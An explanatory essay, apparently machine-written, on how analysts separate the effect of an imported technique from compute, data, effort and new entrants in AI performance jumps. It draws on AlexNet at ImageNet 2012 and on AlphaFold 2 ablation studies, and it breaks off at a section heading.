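# How analysts decide whether a jump in AI performance came from an imported technique or from compute, effort, data or new entrants

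## What has to be separated when a technique arrives in a new field

Attribution means deciding how much of an improvement came from each cause. In artificial intelligence, the problem often comes up when researchers take a method that has succeeded in one field, apply it in another, and see results leap. The method is then an *imported technique*, and the leap is a *performance jump*, an improvement on a measured record much larger than the field's recent rate would predict. The same months have usually also brought faster computers, more data, more skilled work, and often an organisation new to the field. Any of these *rival causes* could account for some or most of the jump. Identifying the cause helps predict what will happen next, because another field that adopts the technique should see a similar jump if the technique was responsible, but will have to buy the faster computers if they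 were.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The textbook case is AlexNet, an image-recognition system that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The contest had run every year since 2010. Its organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs with labels from 1,000 categories, then scored its program on new photographs whose labels they kept back. The program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right.

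*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, lists every entrant with its score. The best team in 2010, from NEC Labs America and two universities, had an error of 28.2%. Xerox Research Centre Europe brought that down to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the Toronto team had an error of 16.4%, and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. Apart from Toronto, no team that year improved on the best result of 2011, though small differences across years mean little because the organisers changed some of the categories between contests. Luck does not plausibly explain the gap between Toronto and Tokyo, because the 99.9% confidence interval for Toronto's error ran from 16.0% to 16.8%, and Tokyo's from 25.7% to 26.7%.

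The better-known error rate for AlexNet, 15.3%, reflects several causes. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single network had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4%, and adding two more networks, first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images, reduced it to 15.3%. Of the 10.9 percentage points between Toronto's best entry and Tokyo's, a single network accounts for 8.0, averaging for 1.8, and the extra networks with their extra data for 1.1. The 8.0-point comparison is not quite like for like, because Tokyo's entry also averaged several classifiers.

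### What arrived with the network

A convolutional network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit responds to a small patch of the image, the same filter applies to every patch, and training adjusts the filters using labelled examples. The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 instead used descriptions of edges and textures that people had designed by hand, and a comparatively simple classifier learned to sort images by those descriptions.

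Convolutional networks were in commercial use by 1998, when LeCun and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a system that used them to read several million bank cheques a day. Early in 2012 Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported near-human accuracy on handwritten digits and half the human error rate on traffic signs. Analysts can use publications like these to date the technique's success in its old field, and the method descriptions that teams file with their entries to date its arrival in the new one. The large convolutional network appears in those descriptions in 2012, with 60 million adjustable parameters.

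Four other things had changed by then, and each left a different kind of record.

**Graphics processors.** Here it helps to distinguish two quantities. *Training compute* is the calculation that goes into building a system. *Run-time compute* is the calculation that the finished system spends on each answer, or on each move if it plays a game. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, works out the training compute for one AlexNet. A single pass over one photograph takes about a billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Learning from the photograph takes about three times the work of a single pass. Training ran through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, so the total is

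$$10^9 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1.2\times10^6 \times 90 \approx 6.5\times10^{17}\ \text{operations.}$$

The team used two graphics processors, chips made for video games that are also good at doing many small calculations at once. Each could manage about 1.6 trillion operations a second, against 0.2 trillion for an ordinary four-core processor of the time, so the pair was sixteen times as fast on paper. Training took five to six days, and would have taken well over a month on the ordinary processor. Hardware specifications and training times are the records to look for, but they don't show that Toronto had hardware its rivals lacked. The University of Amsterdam had also used a graphics processor, with a different method, to train its winning entry in the 2011 localisation contest, which asks where in the picture the object is.

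Run-time compute also went up. AlexNet classified each photograph ten times, using five crops and their mirror images, and averaged the results. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this lowered the top-5 error on the 2010 test photographs from 18.3% to 17.0%. The 1.3-point improvement took ten times the run-time compute and had nothing to do with convolution as such.

**Data.** The 2010 ImageNet contest used 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the older contest it followed, had 19,737 images in 20 categories that year, so ImageNet's collection was about 74 times larger. The contest's documentation dates this increase to 2010, and the training set, which every team had, stayed the same size through 2012. Data alone therefore cannot explain why 2012 differed from 2011, or why Toronto beat Tokyo. The larger collection may still have been necessary for the jump. A network with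 60 million parameters will *overfit* a small collection, fitting the training examples closely but failing on new ones, and Krizhevsky and colleagues thought ImageNet was among the first collections large enough to limit this.

Some of the training methods were very recent. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example, appeared in July 2012. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested it on the 2010 contest photographs, with one guess per photograph. Their convolutional network had an error of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best published result with the older method was 45.7%, so the imported technique would have lost without dropout. The network without dropout also had two fewer layers, because those layers overfitted badly without it, so the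 6.2-point improvement came from dropout and the extra layers together. A simpler rule for each unit's output, the rectified linear unit, let a small test network reach a set level of training error six times faster. Data augmentation, which here meant randomly cropping and reflecting the photographs, multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the resulting examples were highly repetitive. Analysts can use publication dates to tell when each method arrived, but they need experiments to measure how much it contributed.

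The Toronto team was a *new entrant*, an organisation competing in a field for the first time with its own staff, tools and budget. It does not appear in the entry lists for 2010 or 2011. A new entrant brings a different amount of *effort*, the skilled work that goes into a problem, which can be measured in people, time, experiments or money. Toronto's headcount was not unusually large. The entry lists name three people for Toronto in 2012, twelve for the NEC team in 2010, and two for Xerox in 2011. Its effort may have been larger when measured in experiments, though nobody seems to have counted the runs. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a historian's account for the Computer History Museum, that Krizhevsky adjusted and retrained the network for about a year on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house.

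Toronto's result did not depend on having Krizhevsky on the team, however skilled a programmer he was, because other groups surpassed it within a year. The Amsterdam and Oxford groups entered in 2012 with older methods and had error rates of 29.6% and 27.0%. In 2013, when the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, the same two groups had error rates of 14.3% and 15.2%, both better than Toronto's 16.4% the year before.

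### The size of the jump

How big a jump was it? Researchers often answer in years. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues to how AI will develop, sets out the calculation in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record.}$$

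Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts notes jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years "large".

AlexNet is not on the list. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points the next year, which is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, or about three years more than expected. Halving a small error may be harder than cutting a point from a large one, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures progress by the logarithm of the error, which gives four years, and by its reciprocal, which gives six.

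This deserves little weight because the prior trend consists of only two points. On the raw scale, at 2.4 points a year, a program that made no mistakes would have scored a jump of 9.75 years and still missed the threshold. On the reciprocal scale, an error of about 13.3% would have been enough to reach it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one ten-year jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but the group had picked trends that looked likely to have them, and many had far longer records. Years of progress measure how surprising a result is, but they don't show which of the five changes produced it.

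The choice of scale matters in other fields too, and two scales come up often enough to need explaining. Chess and Go players, and programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, have an *Elo rating*, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated $d$ points higher should take a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, so about 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. Protein researchers have *CASP*, a blind test held every two years, where DeepMind's AlphaFold first competed in 2018. The organisers give each team the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet made public, and the teams predict the shapes. The usual accuracy score, *GDT*, runs from 0 to 100. It takes the percentage of the protein's amino acids that the prediction places within a set distance of their true position, and averages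 it over four distances from one to eight ten-billionths of a metre.

### What "the technique caused it" can mean

The claim that convolutional networks caused the 2012 jump could be about how much the network adds when everything else stays fixed, or about how much of the total gain it deserves credit for. It could also mean that without the network, the jump would have come much later or not at all. People often confuse these claims, and the answers can be quite different.

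Experimenters have two main ways to measure a technique's effect with everything else fixed. An *ablation* removes one part of a system, rebuilds or retrains the rest, and measures the loss. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of AlexNet's middle layers, for instance, single-guess accuracy dropped by about two points. A *matched comparison* gives the old method the same compute, data and tuning as the new one. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, did part of this for Fisher vectors, the hand-designed method behind Tokyo's 2012 entry. On a PASCAL VOC benchmark, a network much like AlexNet scored 77.4 out of 100, and an earlier version of the Fisher vector method scored 61.7. With better settings and the same data augmentation as the network, Fisher vectors scored 68.0, and the augmentation alone accounted for 2.7 points of the gain.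 This shrank the gap from 15.7 points to 9.4, which is still large. But the comparison did not match the training data, because the network had first learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the Fisher vectors had not.

"Everything else fixed" also leaves open the level at which the other factors are fixed. *HEp-2 Cell Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compared the same two methods on microscope images of human cells. Without data augmentation, the network got 88.85% right and Fisher vectors 91.60%. With augmentation for both, the network was more accurate. An analyst could therefore correctly report that the imported technique hurt or helped, depending on whether the comparison used augmentation. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the two changes together yield more than their separate effects combined.

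Dividing credit between the parts of a system is a separate problem because their effects interact. In the dropout experiment, the new system improved on the older method by 3.3 points, from 45.7% to 42.4%. Removing only dropout from the new system loses 6.2 points, while removing the network as well, which restores the older method, loses 3.3 points in total. If each part is credited with the loss that follows its removal, the network and dropout together get 9.5 points of credit for a 3.3-point improvement. Further experiments won't fix this, because the effects have all been measured and analysts still need a rule for dividing them.

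The historical claim needs different evidence again. Hsu records that a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, running on graphics processors, won four image-recognition contests in 2011. So a second group had the method and the hardware a year before AlexNet, and the ImageNet photographs were open to anyone. Without the Toronto team, someone else might have produced the jump a year or two later, but this is a guess, since nobody from Schmidhuber's laboratory appears in the ImageNet entry lists for 2012 and its successes had been on smaller collections. Without convolutional networks, the older methods would have had to close the 9.4-point gap by themselves, and their progress had just dropped from 2.4 points a year to nothing.

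So one can consistently believe that the network added many points in a fair test, that its share of the gain is undefined until someone chooses a rule for dividing the gain, and that Toronto's entry made the result happen only slightly sooner.

### Why the causes arrive together

The possible causes of a jump in performance mostly arrive together, for systematic reasons. If their timing were random, a long enough record would separate their effects, because some years would bring new hardware without a new method and others a new method without new hardware.

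A new technique and more compute can arrive in a field together because cheaper compute makes an old method usable. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply at scale to high-resolution images until graphics processors became powerful enough. Data can have the same effect. According to Hsu, Sutskever already believed that networks would improve with more examples, and ImageNet gave him the chance to try. The size of the collection is part of why anyone brought the technique to this contest.

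The other reason runs in the opposite direction, because money and people follow a method once it looks promising. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the 21 of the previous three years combined, and 2014 drew 36. Google bought the company that the three Toronto researchers had formed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite figures of $7 billion for private investment in AI start-ups in 2012 and $40 billion in 2018, and they think the money was probably important in keeping methods improving. They also found that by 2019 better methods had cut the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's level by a factor of 44. Hardware, at its traditional rate of improvement, would have become 11 times more efficient, for a combined gain of nearly 500 times. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers a longer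 span, found that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The change coincides with the rise of deep learning, the family of many-layered networks to which AlexNet belongs. Performance in those years therefore correlates strongly with both the technique and the compute, so neither correlation can show how much each contributed.

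The contest's organisers faced this problem in object detection, where a program must find and outline every object in a picture. The winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the training data had also grown. To separate the effect of data from that of technique, Russakovsky and colleagues tracked the Amsterdam team, which had won in 2013. Its 2013 system scored 26.3 when only the training set was changed to the larger 2014 one, so 3.7 points came from data. Its improved 2014 method scored 32.0 on the same set, a further gain of 5.7 points. Adding photographs from the classification contest raised the score to 35.4, so another 3.4 points came from data. The organisers concluded that the rise came from "impressive algorithmic innovation" and not only from more data.

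That is true but incomplete. Along the Amsterdam path, data contributed 7.1 points and the method 5.7. The remaining 8.5 points, from 35.4 to 43.9, separate Amsterdam's system from the winner's, which came from a team at Google. Google had not entered the earlier contests, and its entry differed from Amsterdam's in method, staff and possibly compute. Better methods therefore produced between 5.7 and 14.2 of the 21.3 points, depending on how many of those 8.5 came from the method.

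## Removing the technique and measuring what is lost

Google's 2014 detection entry differed from Amsterdam's in several ways, so an outsider who has only the two scores cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. The team that built a system can isolate the effect of an imported technique through ablation, which means removing the technique and measuring how much performance drops. Ablation is probably the best evidence an analyst can get about what a technique adds to a particular system, provided it is done carefully, since a careless ablation can understate the technique's contribution tenfold.

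### Designing the experiment

The experimenter first has to decide what counts as part of the technique. In AlexNet, "the convolutional network" could mean the shared filters alone, or the filters together with the dropout and rectified linear units introduced with them. On the narrow reading, dropout stays in the network both with and without the filters, so the comparison measures only what the filters add to it. Neither reading is wrong, but researchers considering the technique for their own field would presumably adopt the whole package, so they would want to know how much the whole package improves performance.

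Sometimes the experimenter can delete a layer and connect the layers on either side. More often the system won't run without the removed part, so the experimenter replaces it with an older or simpler part that does the same job. The experiment then compares the new part with that substitute, so a weak substitute makes the technique look better than it is.

Compute and data should stay fixed when a technique is removed, but removing part of a system usually makes it smaller and reduces the compute it needs. AlexNet lost two points of accuracy when any one of its middle layers was removed, and some of that loss may have come from the reduction in compute. A stricter test would enlarge the remaining layers until both versions needed the same compute to train.

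The reduced system also needs its own tuning. Engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each round of examples shifts the network, by trying values on the full system. The reduced system may work best with different values, and if nobody looks for them, the measured drop in performance includes the effect of bad settings. Looking for them takes a lot of compute because every value tried requires another training run.

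Both versions then need training from scratch, several times each, with a different *random seed* every time. The seed is a number that determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. It can matter a great deal, as Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, found when they rebuilt AlphaFold 2, the system DeepMind entered in CASP in 2020, as open-source software. They trained the same design five times with the original procedure. Two runs learned quickly, two learned late, and one never got going. Stalled runs sat between 0.30 and 0.35 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while normal ones passed 0.8. Suppose a researcher had removed some useless part, trained once, and happened to get a stalled run. The researcher would have reported that the part was worth about half the scale. (Ahdritz and colleagues later changed how the procedure caps large errors,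 and all 15 runs with the new version learned quickly.)

The last step is to calculate an interval for the loss. Experimenters often use the *bootstrap*. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the average loss, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. It accounts for luck in the choice of test cases but not for luck in training, which experimenters can measure only by repeating the training with more seeds.

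### Removing one part, or adding one

Everything so far concerns removing a part from the full system. An experimenter can also add one part to the old system, and the two procedures may give very different answers. Take an old method that scores 70 and a new system that adds two parts, A and B:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 70 |
| A only | 89 |
| B only | 89 |
| Both parts | 90 |

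Suppose two parts of a system, A and B, do the same job and together raise its score by 20 points. Removing either one from the full system lowers the score by only one point, because the other still does the job. Someone who ran only those two experiments would conclude that the parts were worth 2 points together, but removing both lowers the score by 20. Adding the parts one at a time overstates their contribution instead. Either part alone raises the old score by 19 points, so the two would be credited with 38 points of a 20-point improvement.

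The gap between the two procedures is the interaction. If $v$ stands for the score of each version,

$$v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\text{neither}) = 90-89-89+70 = -18.$$

The loss from removing a part equals the gain from adding it alone plus this interaction, here $19-18=1$. When two parts depend on each other, the interaction is positive and removal overstates each part's contribution, as it did with AlexNet's network and dropout.

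AlphaFold 2 is a real example of redundancy. Before it predicts a protein's shape, it searches databases for the sequences of related proteins, including BFD and MGnify, which contain genetic sequences from environmental samples. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that removing BFD lowered accuracy on the 2020 contest proteins by 0.4 GDT on average, and removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the single losses. Most proteins hardly changed in these tests, while a few changed by more than 20 points, so few proteins had a loss close to the average.

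The better procedure depends on what the analyst wants to know. Removing a part tests whether the finished system still needs it. Adding it to an older system comes closer to measuring what another field would gain by adopting that part alone, but a technique that needs a lot of compute may add nothing to an old system that has little. Testing every combination would expose all the interactions, but eight parts have $2^8=256$ combinations. A full training of AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, so 256 of them would take nearly eight years on the same hardware. In practice, a team can test the single removals and the few pairs of parts it suspects do the same job.

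### What AlphaFold 2 imported and what DeepMind built

AlphaFold 2 is a good subject for ablation because it combines techniques from several fields with many that DeepMind designed for proteins, and because it won the 2020 contest, CASP14, by a wide margin. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

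The program starts from an *alignment*, a table in which each row is the sequence of a related protein and each column is a position along the chain. Positions that tend to change together over evolution are often close together in the folded protein. A second table has an entry for each pair of amino acids in the target protein, recording how the two relate. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, then updates each table using the other. Many of these updates use *attention*, an operation that revises each entry using a weighted combination of other entries, where the weighting is learned. For the pair table, DeepMind added *triangle updates*, which revise the entry for amino acids $i$ and $j$ using the entries that link each of them to a third, $k$, because the distances between three points have to be consistent with one another.

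The structure module then places every amino acid in space and adjusts the positions over eight rounds. It uses *invariant point attention*, which weights the influence of amino acids on one another partly by their positions in three dimensions and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. Finally, the program runs the whole network three more times, each time feeding the previous output back in, a process DeepMind calls *recycling*.

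Attention came from language processing, where it had been successful since 2017, and then from image recognition. Jumper and colleagues also adapted a training method from the language model BERT, hiding parts of the alignment and training the network to fill them in. Self-distillation came from image classification. A trained network predicts structures for about 350,000 sequences whose structures nobody has measured, and a new network trains on the most confident predictions alongside the measured structures. Computer vision also has methods similar to recycling. DeepMind developed the triangle updates, the invariant point attention, the constant exchange between the two tables and the main measure of training error specifically for this problem. Even here, imported and original techniques are hard to separate, because the triangle updates and invariant point attention both build on the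 imported idea of attention.

### The AlphaFold 2 ablations

Jumper and colleagues tested their ablated networks on two sets of proteins. For the first, they used GDT to score 87 domains (sections of a protein that fold more or less as a unit) from CASP14. The second set was 2,261 complete chains for which no similar known structure covered more than 30% of the chain. They scored these by lDDT, which checks whether the distances between nearby atoms are right without overlaying the prediction on the true structure. They trained the baseline with three seeds and reported each variant as a difference from the baseline's average score, with 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples.

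The baseline lacked self-distillation, which the winning system used. The published chart therefore shows self-distillation as an addition, while every other variant is a removal. Eight of those variants remove one component and one removes two. Several put something else in place of what they removed. For example, one replaced the full alignment with simple statistics about which amino acids occur together.

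The chart plots the effects without printing their values, so any loss quoted to a decimal place is an estimate read off the graph. The axis marks go down to a loss of 20 for the CASP14 domains but only to a loss of 4 for the other chains. The two panels use different measures and different proteins, but an analyst who looked at only one could easily misjudge how much the design mattered. The effects of individual parts are mostly described in words. Jumper and colleagues write that self-distillation "considerably improves" accuracy and that recycling contributes "markedly". According to Ahdritz and colleagues, templates, which are known structures of related proteins that the program can consult, made little difference except where the alignment had few or no sequences.

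AlphaFold2 did almost as well when a plain calculation of the coordinates replaced invariant point attention, which many researchers had expected to be central to the system. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper before publication, called this "shocking" in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) and asked what all the machinery had been for.

AlQuraishi answered that the test had left recycling on. Both invariant point attention and recycling refine a first draft of the structure, the former by working with positions in space and the latter by sending the draft through the entire network again. When invariant point attention is missing, the later passes can make most of the same corrections. When Jumper and colleagues removed both, accuracy dropped considerably. AlQuraishi thought this result reflected rather well on invariant point attention, because eight rounds of it,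 all sharing the same parameters, could substitute for three extra passes through 48 blocks.

That last step assumes that removing recycling alone also reduces performance only slightly, and AlQuraishi's reading looks too generous on this point. A reader replied that the chart shows a large drop without recycling, and the paper's own word "markedly" also suggests one. So the two parts are probably not interchangeable in the way A and B are. Recycling seems able to compensate for the loss of invariant point attention much better than the reverse. The main lesson still holds, though, because the small drop from removing invariant point attention never measured what it could do.

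The effect of removing a technique also depends on the protein, which averages over all the proteins hide. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and AlQuraishi notes that several parts matter most for those proteins. Training on hidden pieces of the alignment is critical when there are few related sequences, but stops helping when there is only one, because there is no family to learn from. The double removal also does the most harm to proteins with few known relatives. Researchers in a field with many easy cases could therefore remove a valuable technique and find almost no average loss.

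If the imported technique is attention, the chart doesn't show how much it contributed, because none of the variants removes attention altogether. The nearest one removes the triangle updates and some related refinements and falls back on *axial attention*, a version from computer vision that works along the rows and columns of a table. Its drop in performance measures how much DeepMind's additions improved on a fairly standard import. The variants without hidden-piece training and with self-distillation also test imports, but smaller ones. An analyst would need a further experiment to credit the CASP14 result to the transformer, the attention-based network from language processing.

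### Switching parts off without retraining

A test that takes less compute is to bypass some parts of a trained network. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, did this on 154 proteins, running OpenFold's software with the parameters DeepMind had trained for AlphaFold 2. They measured accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, and kept only proteins on which the intact network scored at least 0.7.

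Skipping the transition layers, which are small general-purpose layers that process each entry of a table separately, did the most damage. The median loss was 0.829 for those in the alignment pathway and 0.765 for those in the pair pathway, so almost nothing was left. Every later layer had been trained with their output and none was retrained without it, so these losses don't show that the transition layers caused most of AlphaFold 2's success.

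The triangle updates show the difference between the two kinds of test. They come in two versions, one that uses attention and one that multiplies entries together and needs less computation. Jumper and colleagues report that networks with only one of the two could still produce highly accurate structures, though networks with both did better. When Hayes and Krishnan bypassed the attention version in the trained network, little changed for most proteins. When they bypassed the multiplying version, the results varied widely from protein to protein, and with neither version accuracy was poor. The trained network evidently relied on the multiplying version for some proteins, although a network can learn to produce accurate structures without it. Bypassing parts of a trained network is useful for understanding how it works, but can badly exaggerate a part's importance when used for attribution.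 The choice of proteins may bias the results in the other direction, since parts that help mainly with hard proteins will look dispensable on a set that leaves out the hardest ones.

Bypassing is enough to test run-time compute, for example, because the question is only whether the finished system needs it. At CASP14 DeepMind ran the main part of its network several times on each protein, with different random selections from the alignment, and combined the results. Jumper and colleagues later found that without this step accuracy was the same or very nearly the same, and the program ran eight times faster. That rules out this extra run-time compute as an important cause of the jump. It does not rule out recycling, which is also partly run-time compute and does seem to matter.

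### Cutting the data instead

Ablation can test rival causes as well as techniques. Researchers would have to train AlphaFold 2 on less data to find out how far its accuracy depended on the large public archive of protein structures, but DeepMind had not released its training code. This was one reason for building OpenFold. Ahdritz and colleagues first showed that their copy matched the original, with a mean lDDT of 0.911 against 0.913 on nearly 200 recent proteins. The match isn't fully independent, because they used structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 for self-distillation. They left those predictions out of the reduced-data runs so that nothing from the full archive could leak in.

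When the model was trained on 10,000 randomly chosen chains, 7.6% of the experimental structures, its accuracy passed 0.81 within 7,000 training steps. With all the data, accuracy peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With 1,000 chains, or 0.76%, it reached 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved at CASP13 in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the new design was about 100 times as data-efficient as the old one.

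The exact factor is somewhat uncertain because the two scores come from different sets of proteins. The small networks also missed finer details, such as the rarer local shapes a chain can form. But it seems safe to conclude that the new design, given a hundredth as many known structures, still performed about as well as the best system of 2018.

The researchers then withheld whole families of shapes. Proteins fall into *topologies*, groups whose chains follow a similar path through space. On the common test set, the network scored 0.806 when trained on all the available topologies, 0.678 with a tenth of them and 0.567 with a twentieth. The tenth contained about 6,400 chains, yet the network did worse than it had with 5,000 chains picked at random, so the variety of shapes mattered more than the number of chains. Networks trained almost entirely on helices or almost entirely on sheets, the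 two main building blocks of protein structure, still scored 0.689 and 0.713 respectively. They seem to have learned from small local patterns that recur across very different proteins.

Growth in the archive, then, is a weak alternative explanation for AlphaFold 2's performance. The training cutoff also supports this conclusion. DeepMind trained the system on structures released by 30 April 2018, so the structures that laboratories published over the next two years contributed nothing to its training. They could still serve as templates, but templates made little difference on average.

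Ahdritz and colleagues cut the number of structures but left the sequence alignments unchanged, and they point out that alignments alone contain a lot of structural information. Earlier methods had extracted some of it without learning from any known structures. In DeepMind's own test, removing both BFD and MGnify lowered accuracy by 6.1 GDT. Better sequence databases may therefore explain a modest part of the field's progress. They explain less of DeepMind's lead, because BFD was public and several other teams at CASP14 used it.

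The OpenFold runs give more ambiguous evidence about how much training compute mattered. The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its total training time, or 1,500 of some 50,000 GPU-hours. But the remaining 10% is roughly the difference between scores of 0.83 and 0.91, and that difference largely decides a contest in which entrants need near-experimental accuracy.

### Papers that leave the experiment out

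Many papers are not this thorough. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that researchers often propose several changes at once without the ablations that would identify the source of the gain, which sometimes comes entirely from one of the changes or from better tuning. But they considered ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

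Later reviews supported the complaint with numbers. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods could often beat six of those seven. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues re-tested published changes to the transformer for language models and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. When a paper attributes its gains to its headline technique without an ablation, an analyst should treat that explanation as a hypothesis. Imported techniques need particular care because the import, rather than the tuning, is usually what makes the paper interesting.

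### The work behind the finished system

Even a perfect ablation can explain only the finished system, because it compares the final design with variants of that design. It leaves out the designs that failed and the people who tried them. We know, for example, that DeepMind developed the multiplying version of the triangle update as a less compute-intensive replacement for the attention version, then found that the two worked best together and kept both. But no ablation will show how many other replacements the team tried and dropped. AlQuraishi thought the system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers, and guessed that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to match it.

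The OpenFold experiments share this limit. The network trained on 1,000 chains used a design that DeepMind had developed with the whole archive available for testing ideas. A team with only 1,000 structures might never have found that design.

DeepMind's *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a rare case from the contest in which effort had a measurable effect. Researchers took weekly turns running the system and inspecting its predictions. One target was an enormous protein of 2,180 amino acids, and on chains that long the network sometimes left parts of the structure almost unfolded. Staff worked around the problem by predicting sections separately and feeding them back in as templates. They then looked for the cause and found that training on longer stretches of protein, 384 amino acids instead of 256, fixed it.

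Manual work on this target and two others raised DeepMind's average over the whole contest by 1.14 GDT relative to the automated system as it stood when each target came out, but by only 0.01 relative to the system at the end of the contest. By then the staff had built most of what they learned into the program, where an ablation would measure it as part of the technique.

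## Giving the older method the same compute, data and tuning

A matched comparison takes the best method the field had before the import and gives it the same compute, data and tuning as the new one. If the new method still leads, extra resources can't explain the lead. An ablation, which removes part of the new system, rarely settles whether they do, because the older method at its best may be much stronger than whatever replaces the imported technique.

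### What to match

Compute is the hardest resource to equalise, because people measure it in parameters, operations, hours or money, and the choice of measure can more or less determine which method comes out ahead. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three transformer variants whose ranking reverses when the measure changes. A Universal Transformer runs the same layer repeatedly, so it has few parameters but performs many operations. A Switch Transformer stores a huge number of parameters but uses a small share of them on each word.

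Giving each method the same number of passes through the training data doesn't equalise compute, because a pass takes far more computation for some methods than for others. *LeVJEPA* (2026), which introduces a way to train networks on video with less compute, reports one comparison in which every method made 240 passes and another in which every method used the same number of operations, which allowed the new method 1,085 passes. With operations equal, the new method led by 7.6 points on ImageNet but trailed the strongest rival by 3.2 points on a test of recognising movements.

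Running time and cost depend on the chip as well as the method. An engineer deciding what to adopt should probably still compare methods at equal time and cost, since those are what the engineer will spend. An analyst who wants to separate the effect of a technique from that of compute should give both methods the same number of operations, then check whether the technique also suits current hardware.

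Comparing methods at one training budget is not enough either, because the gap between them may change as training gets longer. *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (2026) tests a transformer for physical simulation at several training lengths between 10,000 and 50,000 steps. Without attention between its tokens, the network's error in the volume stayed within 4% of the full version's at every length. A version reduced to plain feed-forward layers had 2.4 times the full version's error after the shortest training and 3.2 times after the longest, so a short test alone would have understated the gap.

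### How many tuning trials, and who runs them

Tuning is easy to overlook because papers often leave it out. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, treat it as a budget like any other. Suppose an experimenter tries settings at random, and a single trial has probability $F(v)$ of scoring $v$ or less. Then

$$P(\text{best of } n \text{ trials} \le v) = F(v)^n,$$

so the best score tends to rise with the number of trials even though the method hasn't changed. If one setting in twenty works well, ten trials will find a good one 40% of the time and fifty trials 92% of the time. Dodge and colleagues found that the winning model could change with the budget. In one of their cases, an experimenter would have needed about 55 trials and 18 days to expect to match the published score. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) describes the usual direction of the effect: with few trials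 a small model may look better than a large one, and with many trials worse.

The old method needs its own tuning, just as an ablated system does, so copying the new method's settings to it does not make the comparison fair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compares optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its parameters. Developers had claimed that their new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Once Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser carefully, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

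Whoever does the tuning tends to have a stake in the result. A new method's developers have little reason to spend weeks improving the older one, and may not know how to tune it well. The older method's supporters have more reason to improve it than the new one. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) reports that many claims for transformers and other new designs in three-dimensional medical imaging did not hold up in comparisons with a well-configured convolutional network. The paper came from the German cancer research centre that had developed nnU-Net, the winning framework. Its conclusion is probably right, but it would be easier to assess if readers knew how many tuning trials each side had.

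### Transformers and convolutional networks for images

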